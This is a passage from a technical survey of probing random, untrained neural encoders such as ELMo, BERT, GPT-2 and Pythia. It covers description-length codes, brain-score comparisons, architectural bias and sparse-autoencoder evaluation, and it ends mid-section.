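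However, the receiver can't train the same probe without the labels, so the sender also has to convey the probe in some way. The extra bits this takes can distinguish a trained encoder from a random one even when their vectors contain equal information about the labels. There are two common ways to count these bits.

### The online code

In the online code, the sender never transmits the probe's weights. The sender and receiver agree in advance on the probe's design, its starting weights and its training procedure. The sender transmits a first block of labels with the uniform code, and both sides train the same probe on it. The sender uses that probe to encode the next block, both sides retrain on everything sent so far, and so on. The codelength is

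L(online) = t(1)·log₂K − Σ from i = 1 to S−1 of log₂ p(i)(labels t(i)+1 to t(i+1))

where S is the number of blocks, t(i) is the number of labels sent after i blocks, and p(i) is the probe trained on those labels. Voita and Titov used eleven blocks. The first held 0.1% of the data, and each later one roughly doubled the amount sent so far.

Here is an invented example with 800 labels, two classes and two encoders. The last two columns give the cost in bits per label.

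| Labels sent | Labels the probe has trained on | Encoder A | Encoder B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 0 (uniform code) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 101–200 | 100 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 201–400 | 200 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 401–800 | 400 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Total bits | | 210 | 320 |

After 400 labels, the probe does equally well with both encoders, so a single test at that point would show no difference. Encoder B still has a longer codelength because its probe learned more slowly. Plotting the number of bits needed to encode each label against the number of training labels gives a learning curve, and the online codelength is the area under it. Zhang and Bowman's test with 1% of the labels measured performance at one point on such a curve.

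The online codelength also gives an estimate of how many bits it takes to learn the probe. If the final probe, trained on all 800 labels, could encode them at 0.1 bits each, the labels alone would take 80 bits. The estimate would be the remaining 130 bits for encoder A and 240 for encoder B. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes this quantity as the area between the learning curve and its final level.

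In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) proved that the average remainder is an upper bound on the description length of the trained weights. Their proof assumes that the network fits its training labels almost perfectly. Small probes often don't, so for most probes the remainder is still an informal estimate.

### The variational code

The variational code includes the probe's weights explicitly:

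L(variational) = KL(β ‖ α) − E[ Σ log₂ p_θ(y(i) | x(i)) ]

Here α is the prior distribution over the weights, which both sides agree on in advance, and β is the distribution that training produces. The first term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far β has moved from α and gives the number of bits needed to describe the probe. The second term is the expected number of bits needed to encode the labels when the weights θ are drawn from β.

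A weight costs more if the probe needs it to be precise or far from what the prior expects. Suppose the prior for one weight is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and β for that weight is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The cost is

log₂(1/σ) + (σ² + μ² − 1) / (2·ln 2)

A weight that training leaves at the prior takes no bits to encode. A weight of 1 takes 3.3 bits with σ = 0.1 and 6.6 bits with σ = 0.01. Voita and Titov used a prior that favours weights near zero, so training also removed units that the probe didn't need.

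The variational and online codes can give different description lengths. Blier and Ollivier trained networks to classify images of handwritten digits, and their best variational code took 22.2 kbits, compared with 4.1 kbits for the online code. The two codes give much closer results for ELMo, which Voita and Titov found surprising. They suggested that the earlier discrepancy came from the particular variational method used.

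### Random ELMo on seven tasks

Voita and Titov computed both codes for the seven edge-probing tasks whose accuracies are reported earlier, using the same random ELMo layers on top of a trained layer 0.

The part-of-speech data contains 2,070,382 training labels from 48 classes, so the uniform codelength is 2,070,382 × log₂48, or about 11.56 million bits (11,292 kbits at 1,024 bits per kbit). The variational codelength is 209 kbits for the first trained layer and 273 kbits for the first random layer. Compression, the uniform codelength divided by the variational one, is 54.0 for the trained layer and 41.4 for the random one.

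The random network's codelength is 31% longer, which looks like a bigger difference than the one between the corresponding accuracies, 97.8% and 95.7%. But its error rate is nearly twice as high (4.3% against 2.2%), so codelength doesn't automatically make the difference look larger.

The table gives codelengths in kbits for layer 0 and for the first contextual layer of each network.

| Task | Online, layer 0 | Online, random | Online, trained | Variational, layer 0 | Variational, random | Variational, trained |
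|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 462 | 294 | 192 | 483 | 273 | 209 |
| Constituents | 1,149 | 1,081 | 570 | 1,181 | 877 | 603 |
| Dependencies | 175 | 106 | 74 | 158 | 103 | 80 |
| Entities | 40 | 35 | 27 | 40 | 34 | 27 |
| Semantic roles | 381 | 365 | 212 | 411 | 306 | 228 |
| Coreference | 60 | 65 | 51 | 57.4 | 54.5 | 50.3 |
| Relations between nouns | 15.9 | 11.8 | 8.8 | 11.5 | 9.7 | 8.0 |

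The trained layer has the shorter codelength in all 14 comparisons. The second layer has one exception, coreference, where the variational code takes 56.8 kbits with trained ELMo and 54.3 with random ELMo. The online code gives the opposite order, with 55 kbits for trained ELMo and 65 for random ELMo. The variational probe's accuracy is almost the same on both networks (90.3% trained, 90.5% random), so these results are weak evidence that ELMo's second layer learned anything about coreference.

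### Does context help the random network half as much?

Voita and Titov concluded that the gain from context is "at least twice smaller" for the random network than for the trained one. In terms of the share of gain, the random network's share should never exceed 0.5. On part-of-speech compression with the online code, it is

(38.5 − 24.5) / (58.8 − 24.5) ≈ 0.41

which supports the statement. With the variational code, it is

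(41.4 − 23.4) / (54.0 − 23.4) ≈ 0.59

which doesn't.

The result also depends on whether one compares compression or bits saved. On parts of speech, the online code is 168 kbits shorter for the random layer than for layer 0, and 270 kbits shorter for the trained layer, so the random layer achieves 0.62 of the trained layer's saving. The table shows both calculations for every task.

| Task | Compression, online | Compression, variational | Bits saved, online | Bits saved, variational |
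|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Constituents | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.53 |
| Dependencies | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Entities | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Semantic roles | 0.05 | 0.42 | 0.09 | 0.57 |
| Coreference | −0.50 | 0.36 | −0.56 | 0.41 |
| Relations between nouns | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.51 |

The statement holds for compression on all seven tasks with the online code and on five with the variational code. It holds for bits saved on four tasks with the online code and two with the variational code. The evidence from the second layer is weaker, because trained ELMo's second layer is mostly worse than its first, while the random network's two layers are almost identical. At that layer, the random network's share of the compression gain under the variational code is more than half on five tasks.

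Compression gives smaller shares because it divides by the codelength. A little algebra shows that

share of compression gain = share of bits saved × (trained codelength / random codelength)

For parts of speech with the online code, this is 0.62 × 192/294 ≈ 0.41. Dividing by codelengths makes the random network's gain look smaller whenever the trained encoder has the shorter codelength. Both scales are valid, but bits add up across labels and are easier to interpret.

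On every task, the random network's share of the bits saved with the online code is lower than its share of the accuracy gain. The difference is 0.06 or less on parts of speech, constituents, dependencies and entities, about 0.1 on relations, and much larger on semantic roles and coreference. Codelength therefore separates the trained and random networks better than accuracy does, but only modestly better on most of these tasks.

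### Why the codes disagree about random ELMo

The online and variational codelengths differ most for the random network. For constituents, the difference is 204 kbits on the random layer, compared with 32 on layer 0 and 33 on the trained layer. The variational code is shorter for random ELMo on all seven tasks.

Differences in how the probes were trained probably explain much of this. The online code used a standard probe with dropout and early stopping, while the variational probe had no dropout and trained for at least 200 epochs. On the random network, the variational probe scored 81.4% on constituents and 86.6% on semantic roles, compared with 77.6% and 84.4% for the standard probe. On the trained network, it did slightly worse than the standard probe on both tasks. The standard probe evidently failed to extract some usable information from the random vectors, so part of the gap in online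 codelength may come from a training procedure that works better for trained vectors.

The variational probes for the two networks also ended up similar in size. The part-of-speech probe started with 256 units in each of two hidden layers and shrank to 42 and 172 units on trained ELMo and to 50 and 228 on random ELMo. The constituent probe ended with 53 and 227 units on trained ELMo and 57 and 235 on random ELMo.

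Random labels have a much larger effect than random weights. On the first layer of trained ELMo, a probe that started with 1,000 units in each hidden layer kept 55 and 35 of them for real parts of speech, but 272 and 260 for labels assigned at random to word types. The variational codelength rose from 85 to 470 kbits. Codelength therefore may not distinguish random encoders from trained ones as well as it exposes memorised labels.

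*Subspace Chronicles* (Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues, 2023) probed 290 checkpoints of BERT models, from five random initializations, on nine tasks, and expressed each variational codelength as a percentage of the codelength at step 0, before any training. This avoids using the uniform code as the baseline, which is easy to beat when some labels are much more common than others. By this measure, trained ELMo's part-of-speech codelength is 77% of random ELMo's with the variational code and 65% with the online code. In the BERT models, most of the improvement in syntactic tasks came early, with F1 rising steeply between steps 1,000 and 10,000 of 2 million.

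### Dependence on the amount of labelled data

Codelength depends on the dataset and its size, so a larger dataset can reverse which of two encoders has the shorter codelength. In *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) showed this for part-of-speech tagging with layers of trained ELMo. With 461 labelled words, layer 0 had the shortest online codelength, at 885 nats against 1,009 for the first contextual layer (a nat is about 1.44 bits). With 474,838 words, the first contextual layer had a shorter codelength than layer 0, at 52,649 nats against 92,403.

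They did not test a random encoder, but the same reversal is likely with one, since Zhang and Bowman's random LSTM beat its own embeddings at part-of-speech tagging only when there was plenty of labeled data. The random encoder's share of the gain in codelength could therefore be negative on a small dataset and positive on a large one.

Whitney and colleagues proposed fixing the quality of the probe instead of the amount of data. They plot a loss-data curve, which shows the loss L(n) on new examples after training on n labels, and choose a target loss ε. One of their measures, the ε sample complexity, is the smallest n for which L(n) ≤ ε. The other, surplus description length, adds up only the loss above the target:

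Σ over n of max(0, L(n) − ε)

Once the probe reaches the target, more data changes neither result. If the probe never reaches it, the method gives only a lower bound. With a target of 0.1 nats, the probe needed 237,967 words on ELMo's first contextual layer and 474,838 on the second. On layer 0, it had not reached the target after 474,838 words.

These measures would suit random encoders well. A probe on Zhang and Bowman's best language model tagged 94.8% of words correctly with 1% of the labels, while a probe on their random LSTM reached only 93.8% with all of them. For a target of 94%, the random LSTM would need more than 100 times as many labels as the language model. For a target of 90%, it needs less than 10% of the labels, so the contrast is much smaller. The comparison therefore depends on the target, which these measures make explicit.

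### Dependence on the prior and the probe

Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020), in *Pareto Probing*, objected that description length depends on the prior, which a researcher can choose to favour certain probes. The scale of an encoder's vectors can also affect description length. In the example above, a weight of 1 with σ = 0.1 cost 3.3 bits. If the encoder's vectors were ten times smaller, an equivalent probe would need a weight of 10 with σ = 1, which would cost 72 bits under the same normal prior. The scale of a random encoder's vectors depends on how researchers draw its weights, so its variational codelength could be long for reasons unrelated to language. Other priors may be less sensitive to scale. Rescaling every encoder's vectors to the same mean and variance before probing would remove the most obvious form of the problem.

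The online code partly answers this objection because it needs no prior over weights. *Pareto Probing* acknowledges that the code allows comparisons between different kinds of probe, because it uses only their predictions. But the probe's design, starting weights and training procedure still favour some solutions over others, much as a prior does.

Voita and Titov replied to the concern about probe design by testing ten probes of different depths and widths. On the first layer of trained ELMo, the online codelength stayed between 87 and 96 kbits for real part-of-speech tags but ranged from 477 to 790 kbits for random labels. Codelength is evidently much less stable when the probe has a lot to memorise. Probes on random encoders memorise more than probes on trained ones, but Voita and Titov did not try the ten designs on random ELMo.

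Other researchers have tried to reduce these choices. In *Evaluating Representations with Readout Model Switching*, Li, Bornschein and Hutter (2023) combine the predictions of several probes under the online code, giving more weight at each example to probes that have recently predicted well. A simple probe can dominate while labels are scarce and a larger one can take over later, and the codelength includes the extra bits needed for switching. They tested this on pretrained image encoders. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) defines variational codes meant to make the choice of prior less arbitrary and proves that asymptotically optimal ones exist for transformer encoders. Because the result is asymptotic, it doesn't determine which prior to use for a probe with a few thousand labels.

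### Searching for a subnetwork

Description length changes how researchers score a probe, while *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* (Cao, Sanh and Rush, 2021) changes the probe itself. Its method switches off some of BERT's weights and trains a small classification head on the output, instead of adding hidden layers on top. Training adjusts a mask that determines which weights are switched off, and the remaining weights stay fixed. The usual version has one mask value for each unit in BERT's 72 main blocks of weights, or 55,296 yes-or-no choices, compared with about 1.2 million adjustable numbers in a full hidden-layer probe.

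They compared both probes on trained BERT, on BERT with random contextual weights and trained embeddings, and on fully random BERT. They measured accuracy for parts of speech, the percentage of words with the correct link and label for dependency parsing, and F1 for entities.

| Task and probe | Trained | Random contextual weights | Everything random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech, subnetwork | 93.4 | 87.5 | 71.5 |
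| Parts of speech, hidden layer | 90.3 | 86.5 | 69.2 |
| Dependency parsing, subnetwork | 86.9 | 54.3 | 39.8 |
| Dependency parsing, hidden layer | 76.7 | 54.1 | 42.8 |
| Entities, subnetwork | 87.9 | 68.1 | 30.8 |
| Entities, hidden layer | 84.8 | 69.4 | 53.3 |

Cao and colleagues describe the subnetwork probe as more accurate than the hidden-layer probe on trained models and less accurate on random ones. It is more accurate on trained models in all three tasks, but it is less accurate on random ones in only three of the six comparisons. On part-of-speech tagging, it is more accurate on both random networks.

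The subnetwork probe still separates trained from random contextual weights better on every task. For dependency parsing, its gap is 32.6 points, compared with 22.6 for the other probe, almost entirely because it recovers more from trained BERT. Scores on the random baseline alone would not show this, since the two probes are within 0.2 points of each other there.

In trained BERT, the surviving weights cluster in particular layers, which are lowest for parts of speech, higher for dependencies and highest for entities. When the contextual weights are random, the surviving weights are spread evenly across the layers.

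### Random vectors are not random encoders

Two other methods report results for "random representations" that don't come from untrained networks. The first uses Bayesian evidence, the probability that a probe assigns to all the labels when one averages over its possible weights:

evidence = ∫ p(labels | vectors, θ)·p(θ) dθ

Here p(θ) is the prior over the probe's weights θ. The evidence is low if the probe is too simple to predict the labels, or so flexible that it spreads its probability over many other labelings. The negative base-2 logarithm of the evidence is a codelength, and the variational codelength is never shorter. In *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021) chose the probe with the highest evidence for each set of vectors, from linear probes to ones with two hidden layers.

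Across 28 tasks, random representations never had higher evidence than pretrained ones. But the random representations were new random numbers for every token, so two occurrences of "the" had unrelated vectors. They contained no information about the sentence, and the best probe just predicted the most common label. Immer and colleagues also tested one fixed random vector per word, which corresponds to a random layer 0 without an encoder.

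They attribute earlier successes with random representations to overfitting. Overfitting doesn't explain Zhang and Bowman's results, because an overfitted probe would do badly on new sentences, and theirs tagged most of the words in them correctly. The evidence for a real random encoder should be higher than for fresh noise, but no one has measured how far it is from the evidence for a trained encoder.

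*Pareto Probing* likewise gives each word type one random vector. It trains many probes of different complexity on each representation and plots the best accuracy achievable at each level. One of its complexity measures is how well a probe can memorise training data with shuffled labels. The area under the resulting curve, the Pareto hypervolume, summarises both accuracy and complexity.

The results depended strongly on the task. On part-of-speech tagging in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, vectors that only identify the word beat BERT at every level of complexity under one measure. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues took this as a reason to use harder tasks. On full dependency parsing in English, BERT's hypervolume was 0.57, against 0.40 for fastText and 0.39 for random word vectors. In Marathi, the three had similar hypervolumes of 0.25, 0.27 and 0.24, respectively.

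The English gap of 0.18 between BERT and random word vectors combines the effects of trained embeddings, word order, the architecture and learned contextual weights. A curve for BERT with random contextual weights would show how much of the gap comes from learning those weights.

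## Do architectures favour language before training?

Conneau and colleagues thought that at least one architecture favours language before training. When their untrained BiLSTM-max performed nearly as well as trained encoders, they wrote that the architecture "must encode priors that are intrinsically good for sentence representations". A prior here is a built-in tendency to represent some things more readily than others. Later evidence supports a weaker claim, that untrained networks preserve information about which words occur and roughly where. This information helps with language tasks, but it would also help with many tasks on sequences that have nothing to do with language.

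### The case for a built-in bias

Conneau and colleagues noted that multiplying embeddings by a random recurrent matrix adds some information about each word's position, which helps a probe with word order. They argued for a further bias because the untrained network scored high on SOMO, the odd-word-out task, where position should not help. This is the weakest part of the argument, because another study's random LSTM scored no better than chance on that task.

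They also cited a parallel in vision, the deep image prior of Dmitry Ulyanov and colleagues, which restores a damaged photograph without learning from any other image. The method starts a convolutional network from random weights and trains it to reproduce the damaged photograph. The network fits shapes and edges before noise, so stopping early gives a cleaner picture. This is good evidence that an architecture can favour natural images. However, training changes the weights, so the result shows what the network learns first rather than what random weights already provide.

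Work on random visual features is a closer parallel to probing. Zhong and Andreas describe two such results in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*. In one, a linear combination of features from a random one-layer convolutional network did about as well as fully trained networks. In the other, changing the architecture improved performance more than training did.

The most striking evidence for language comes from brain recordings. In 2021, Martin Schrimpf and colleagues tested 43 language models on three sets of recordings, each from five to ten people who read or listened to text. Their method resembles probing, but with brain activity in place of linguistic labels. They fitted a linear regression to predict activity at each point in the brain from a model's vectors for the same text. The model's brain score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity on text not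 used to fit the regression.

Training raised the models' scores for predicting brain activity by about 50% on average, so untrained models already reached roughly two thirds of the trained level. Schrimpf and colleagues suggested that the transformer architecture may make a network's computations more brain-like. AlKhamissi and colleagues later proposed thinking of language processing in the brain as an untrained encoder that feeds a trainable decoder.

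Other studies also found above-chance scores, though small ones. *Brains and algorithms partially converge in natural language processing* reports an average correlation of 0.019 with brain scans and 0.018 with magnetic recordings for random versions of 32 transformer architectures. Noise in the recordings keeps even good scores low, but a correlation of 0.019 explains less than 0.04% of the variance. Scores rose with a model's accuracy at predicting words.

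### Do untrained architectures differ?

In *Neural Language Models are not Born Equal to Fit Brain Data*, Pasquiou, Lakretz and colleagues (2022) ran a larger and better controlled comparison. They scanned 51 people listening to the audiobook of *The Little Prince*, 15,435 words in nine runs of about ten minutes. They gave the same text to LSTMs, GPT-2 models and BERT models with one, two or four layers, before and after training. The models had the same vocabulary and layer width, and the trained ones learned from the same training text. As a baseline, they gave each word a fixed random vector, which is equivalent to a random layer 0 without an encoder.

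The regression was fitted on seven runs, with an eighth used to set its penalty on large weights, and tested on the ninth. The table gives average correlations over the quarter of the brain that responded most consistently across listeners. The untrained transformer scores are for four-layer versions and were calculated from the reported differences. The gains may come from versions of a different depth, so the two columns may not add up exactly to the trained scores.

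| | Untrained | Gain from training |
|---|---|---|
| Word vectors without context | 0.063 | 0.015 |
| LSTM | 0.063 | 0.031 |
| BERT | 0.056 | 0.044 |
| GPT-2 | 0.047 | 0.045 |

The untrained LSTM only ties with fixed random vectors. Its share of gain over them is about zero, so its recurrent layers add nothing that the regression can use. It beats both untrained transformers because their shares are negative, so its lead over them doesn't show an architectural advantage.

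Pasquiou and colleagues suggest that all the untrained models mostly capture similar brain responses to repeated words. A fixed vector for "the" lets the regression reuse what it learned about "the" in earlier runs. An untrained transformer gives "the" a different vector in each context, which makes the word harder to recognise. The researchers suspect that the untrained LSTM's vectors vary less across contexts.

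The brain regions that untrained models predicted best also differed from those where training helped most. The top tenth of the brain by each measure overlapped by only 18%. Training helped most in regions that a trained LSTM predicted better than trained word vectors without context. If untrained architectures already processed sentences somewhat as the brain does, one would expect them to do well in these regions too.

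### Simple explanations for the brain scores

Some of the high scores for untrained models come from how researchers divided the data. Schrimpf and colleagues assigned sentences to training and test sets at random, so three sentences of a passage about a clarinet could be in the training set and the fourth in the test set. Brain signals change slowly, partly for reasons unrelated to the text, so the response to the fourth sentence resembles the responses to the other three.

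In *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026) built a model that contains no language and only gives similar vectors to moments close together in time. With random splits, it predicted all three of Schrimpf's datasets about as well as trained GPT2-XL, or better. When they kept whole passages, sentences or stories out of the training set, its score fell to zero, as its design guarantees, while GPT2-XL still predicted some activity. AlKhamissi and colleagues also used random splits, so their brain scores may be inflated in the same way.

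An earlier paper by the same five researchers asked what untrained GPT2-XL still predicts when the test passages are new. Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, used two experiments in which people read short passages, with 384 and 243 sentences. They compared the network with two simple features, the number of words in each sentence and its place in the passage. The part of the network's score that the features account for is

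1 − (R² of features and network together − R² of features) / R² of network

where R² is the fraction of variance in brain activity that a regression predicts. If adding the network to the features improves nothing, the result is 100%. For untrained GPT2-XL, averaged over ten random seeds, it was 98.4% in one experiment and 100% in the other. For trained GPT2-XL, the same two features accounted for only 39% and 61%. Adding word embeddings without context raised these figures to 81% and 90%.

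In the first experiment, layer 0 scored best for six of the ten seeds, so those six scores did not depend on attention or any other contextual processing. In the second experiment, where sentence length mattered more, a later layer always scored best.

The network's design explains why its sentence vectors reflect sentence length. GPT-2's feed-forward layers use an activation function, GELU, that passes large positive numbers through and pushes large negative ones towards zero. Inputs that average zero therefore produce outputs with a positive average, which adds a similar component to every word's vector. Feghhi and colleagues summed the vectors of all the words in a sentence, so an 18-word sentence has about twice as much of this component as a 9-word one.

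The 2026 paper extended the test to all three datasets. In each one, features for position and word rate accounted for more than 98% of what untrained GPT2-XL predicted. Adding the untrained network to these features did not significantly improve predictions at any of 13,553 points in the brain scans, 97 electrodes or 60 larger brain regions. When whole passages were held out, trained models that process text from left to right also no longer did consistently better than trained bidirectional ones.

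Position can be a confound and still track how the brain processes language. Hadidi and colleagues point out that in the electrode data, activity in many places rises over the course of a sentence as the brain constructs its meaning. Both a feature that counts words and an untrained network can predict this rise. The network then predicts activity that reflects a real linguistic process, but this gives no reason to think that the network carries out that process. Hadidi and colleagues limit their conclusions to these three datasets, which don't include the audiobook recordings.

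Reading times raise a similar doubt. In *Artificial Neural Network Language Models Predict Human Brain Responses to Language*, Hosseini, Schrimpf and colleagues tested whether language models could predict how long people spend on each word of a story. Both of their untrained GPT-2 models did so reliably, even the one that could not predict brain scans because of its unusual initialization. The researchers concluded that success on this test was unlikely to reflect how a model represents language, and moved the results to a supplement.

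Several other comparisons point to training as the main source of brain-like vectors:

- *Revealing Vision-Language Integration in the Brain with Multimodal Networks* compared trained and random networks on 278 electrodes. The trained ones won on every electrode, by an average correlation of 0.107.
- In *Topoformer* (2025), an untrained variant of BERT showed some alignment with the brain's language network, but it varied widely between people and was not statistically significant.
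- *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (2025) tested three transformers of similar design trained on other kinds of data. The correlations with brain activity were specific to models trained on human language.

The last result is especially relevant because the training data changed while the architecture stayed similar. If the architecture alone made vectors brain-like, the correlations should have persisted.

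### Extractable, learnable and expressible

"Architectural bias" can refer to three different properties, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

| Property | Question | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Extractable | What can a probe read from random weights? | Freeze the network and train only a probe |
| Learnable | What does training find quickly? | Train the whole network and count examples or steps |
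| Expressible | What can the design compute with suitable weights or inputs? | Look for a solution, or prove that one exists |

Random-encoder probing measures only what can be extracted from an architecture before training, whereas the deep image prior concerns what the architecture can learn. An architecture may do well on one and badly on the other. For example, the convolutional network of Conneau and colleagues scored far below the BiLSTM-max on the top-phrases task before training but nearly matched it afterwards. Random LSTMs also seem to give probes more usable context than random transformers, yet probes recover parse trees better from trained BERT than from trained ELMo. In the audiobook study, the transformers scored lower than the LSTM before training but improved more with training.

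Zhong and Andreas distinguished between what can be extracted from a random transformer and what it can express. They froze the inner layers of two-layer random transformers and trained only the embeddings and output layer. In a stricter version, they also froze the embeddings and trained only the output layer, which is almost the same as linear probing.

The first of the four tasks is to add two numbers and take the remainder after division by 199. The second is to return the value for one label from a list of labels with values. The third is to add two ten-digit numbers. The fourth is to decide whether a string of up to 60 parentheses is balanced; "(())" is balanced and "())(" is not. The table gives median test accuracy in per cent over ten random initializations, with vectors of 1,024 numbers.

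| Task | Output layer trained | Embeddings and output layer trained | Everything trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition with remainder | 0.4 | 100 | 100 |
| Looking up a value | 17.7 | 100 | 100 |
| Ten-digit addition | 27.3 | 100 | 100 |
| Balanced parentheses | 92.3 | 100 | 92.3 |

The random transformer's frozen layers can compute remainders perfectly when the inputs arrive in a suitable form, but a probe for remainders would find almost nothing. Zhong and Andreas found that the trained embeddings move the network's vectors into a small subspace where the random layers happen to perform the right computation. This requires a wide network with many directions available. With vectors of only 16 numbers, accuracy on modular addition was 1.3%.

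They also report that random LSTMs do not offer the same computations. Random transformers therefore do better on this kind of test, while random LSTMs seem to do better when probed for nearby words. Neither result establishes which architecture is better suited to language.

Transformers with random inner layers did badly at memorising arbitrary facts. Zhong and Andreas assigned a random value to each of 262,144 pairs of numbers and trained smaller networks to recall them. A fully trained transformer recalled 80.5% of the values, while one with random inner layers recalled 4.5%. Frozen layers can carry out a short procedure, but arbitrary associations have to be stored in the trained embeddings and output layer, which have limited room. Modelling language requires many such associations, including which words are nouns.

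A transformer with frozen random layers and about 10 million trainable weights predicted the text of simple children's stories only about as well as a fully trained one with 0.7 million. It wrote mostly grammatical sentences that made little sense together. The grammar did not come from the architecture alone, because training on the stories had shaped the model's embeddings.

*Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) pushes the question of what is expressible further. It proves that a prompt can make a transformer with random weights throughout, including the embeddings, reproduce a standard statistical method called the Nadaraya–Watson estimator. Given examples with inputs x(i) and outputs y(i), this method predicts the output for a new input x as a weighted average:

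Σ K(x, x(i))·y(i) / Σ K(x, x(i))

where K is larger for examples closer to x. No weights change, so the prompt has to supply the information about the function. A result this general can't show a preference for language, because it applies equally to functions that have nothing to do with words.

### Preferences at initialization

Untrained transformers have a strong preference for one token, which they predict far too often. Li and colleagues tested where this preference comes from by keeping the embeddings of a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-2 fixed and changing only the random seed for the inner layers. The most frequently predicted token was 23062 with one seed, at all three text lengths they tried, and 20694 with another. The input was a random series of tokens, so it had no grammar or meaning.

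Which token an untrained model favours therefore depends on its random weights, but the tendency to favour one comes from the architecture. The same asymmetry in the activation function that lets untrained GPT2-XL encode sentence length causes this tendency.

A simpler function, ReLU, makes the calculation easy. It keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. If z is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, the mean of ReLU(z) is 1/√(2π) and the mean of its square is 1/2. Two unrelated input vectors, which start with a cosine similarity of about 0, then come out with a similarity of about

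(1/√(2π))² / (1/2) = 1/π ≈ 0.32

Attention strengthens the effect. Averaging T of these vectors keeps what they share and shrinks what they don't, so the similarity between the averages for two unrelated texts is about

T / (T + π − 1)

For texts of 128 tokens, this is 0.98. Real transformers also have residual paths, which weaken the effect by preserving differences between inputs. In a 12-layer GPT-2 design, the average similarity between the final vectors of unrelated inputs was 0.46. It was 0.25 without attention and almost exactly 0 with attention alone.

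The same calculation would apply to a transformer for music or protein sequences, so none of this is specific to language. Li and colleagues report that the preferences persist through training, which complicates the study of trained models. They used these preferences to tell apart models that differ only in their initial seed. They also trace attention sinks, the tendency of trained models to attend heavily to a few tokens such as the first, to differences between positions that exist before training. A feature of a trained language model can therefore come from its initialization without being evidence of a bias towards language.

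### Testing for a bias towards language

A better test would compare human-like languages with artificial ones that are equally regular but follow rules no human language uses. Generic sequence mixing should help with both, but only a bias towards language should help more with the human-like ones.

Recognizing balanced parentheses comes close to testing whether an architecture favours language, because a parenthesis can pair with one far away, much as a verb can agree with a distant subject. Training only the output layer gives a score of 92.3%, but some of that may come from counting. Near-uniform attention gives the output layer an average of all the symbols, which is enough to compare the numbers of opening and closing parentheses and would reject many unbalanced strings without any pairing. Testing only strings with equal numbers of each, such as "))((", would show how much of the score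 is due to counting.

Jennifer White and Ryan Cotterell (2021) trained language models on artificial languages that differ only in word order. Transformers learned some orders more easily than others, while LSTMs showed little preference, and neither pattern matched the tendencies of real languages. Julie Kallini and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 on English and on altered versions of it, including some with shuffled words and some with rules that depend on counting words. GPT-2 learned ordinary English more easily. Both studies measure how easily models learn languages through training, so they do not show whether random weights make human-like rules easier to extract.

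A test would need two languages with the same vocabulary and sentences. In one, the verb agrees in number with its subject, as in "the keys to the cabinet are". In the other, it agrees with whichever noun is nearest the middle of the sentence. The two nouns should be the same average distance from the verb, so that neither has an advantage from being more recent. The verb should also have the same form in singular and plural, or the probe could get the number from the verb itself.

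A probe would then be trained to predict the correct number from a random encoder's vector for the verb. If it does equally well on both languages, the encoder is only mixing sequences. If it does better on the subject rule across many random seeds and enough vocabularies to rule out an accident of the words, that would be evidence of a bias towards language. Training the same networks on each language, and counting how many sentences they need to learn it, would show whether the bias also affects learning.

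## Do newer interpretability methods pass the random-network test?

The probes described so far look for a property that a researcher has labelled in advance. Sparse autoencoders search a network's vectors for features without labels, and other recent work probes large models for truth, geography or the state of a board game. The usual quality scores for sparse autoencoders are often about as high on random transformers as on trained ones. Probes for truth and for the state of an Othello board do far better on trained networks, but a probe for the location of places did only slightly better on one small model after the model was trained.

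### Finding features without labels

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites a network's vector x in two steps:

z = f(W_enc·x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec·z + b_dec

The vector z has many more entries than x, often 16 to 64 times as many, and f sets most of them to zero. In the TopK design, f keeps only the k largest entries. Each entry of z is a feature, and the matching column of W_dec is the direction the feature adds to the reconstruction x̂ when it is active. Training adjusts both matrices so that x̂ stays close to x while only a few features are active at once.

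The method assumes that a network can represent more concepts than its vectors have entries, by giving each concept a direction and using only a few of those directions at a time. Researchers call this superposition. If networks do this, an SAE might recover the directions, and each feature might respond to one concept, such as legal terms.

An SAE can have hundreds of thousands of features, too many for people to inspect, so researchers show a language model the passages on which a feature is most active and ask it to write an explanation. The explanation is then scored with a test called fuzzing, in which a language model reads the explanation and passages with some tokens highlighted, and judges whether the highlighted tokens are the ones that activate the feature. The score is an AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correctly highlighted passage gets a higher rating than a randomly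 chosen incorrectly highlighted one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1.

### Trained and random Pythia models

Heap and colleagues applied this procedure to Pythia models with 70 million, 160 million, 410 million, 1 billion and 6.9 billion weights. They trained TopK SAEs with 64 features for every entry in the model's vectors and 32 features active at a time, then used Llama 3.1 70B to explain and score 100 randomly chosen features from each SAE. They compared five versions of each model.

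| Version | Embeddings | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Redrawn, embeddings kept | Trained | Random, with the mean and variance of each trained matrix |
| Everything redrawn | Random, with the trained mean and variance | Random, with the mean and variance of each trained matrix |
| Step 0 | As they were before training | As they were before training |
| Control | A new random vector every time a token occurs | Trained |

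For the model with 6.9 billion weights, the fuzzing scores of the trained version and the three random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. The SAEs' reconstruction quality was also broadly similar for trained and random models. The gap in fuzzing scores between trained and random models narrowed as model size increased.

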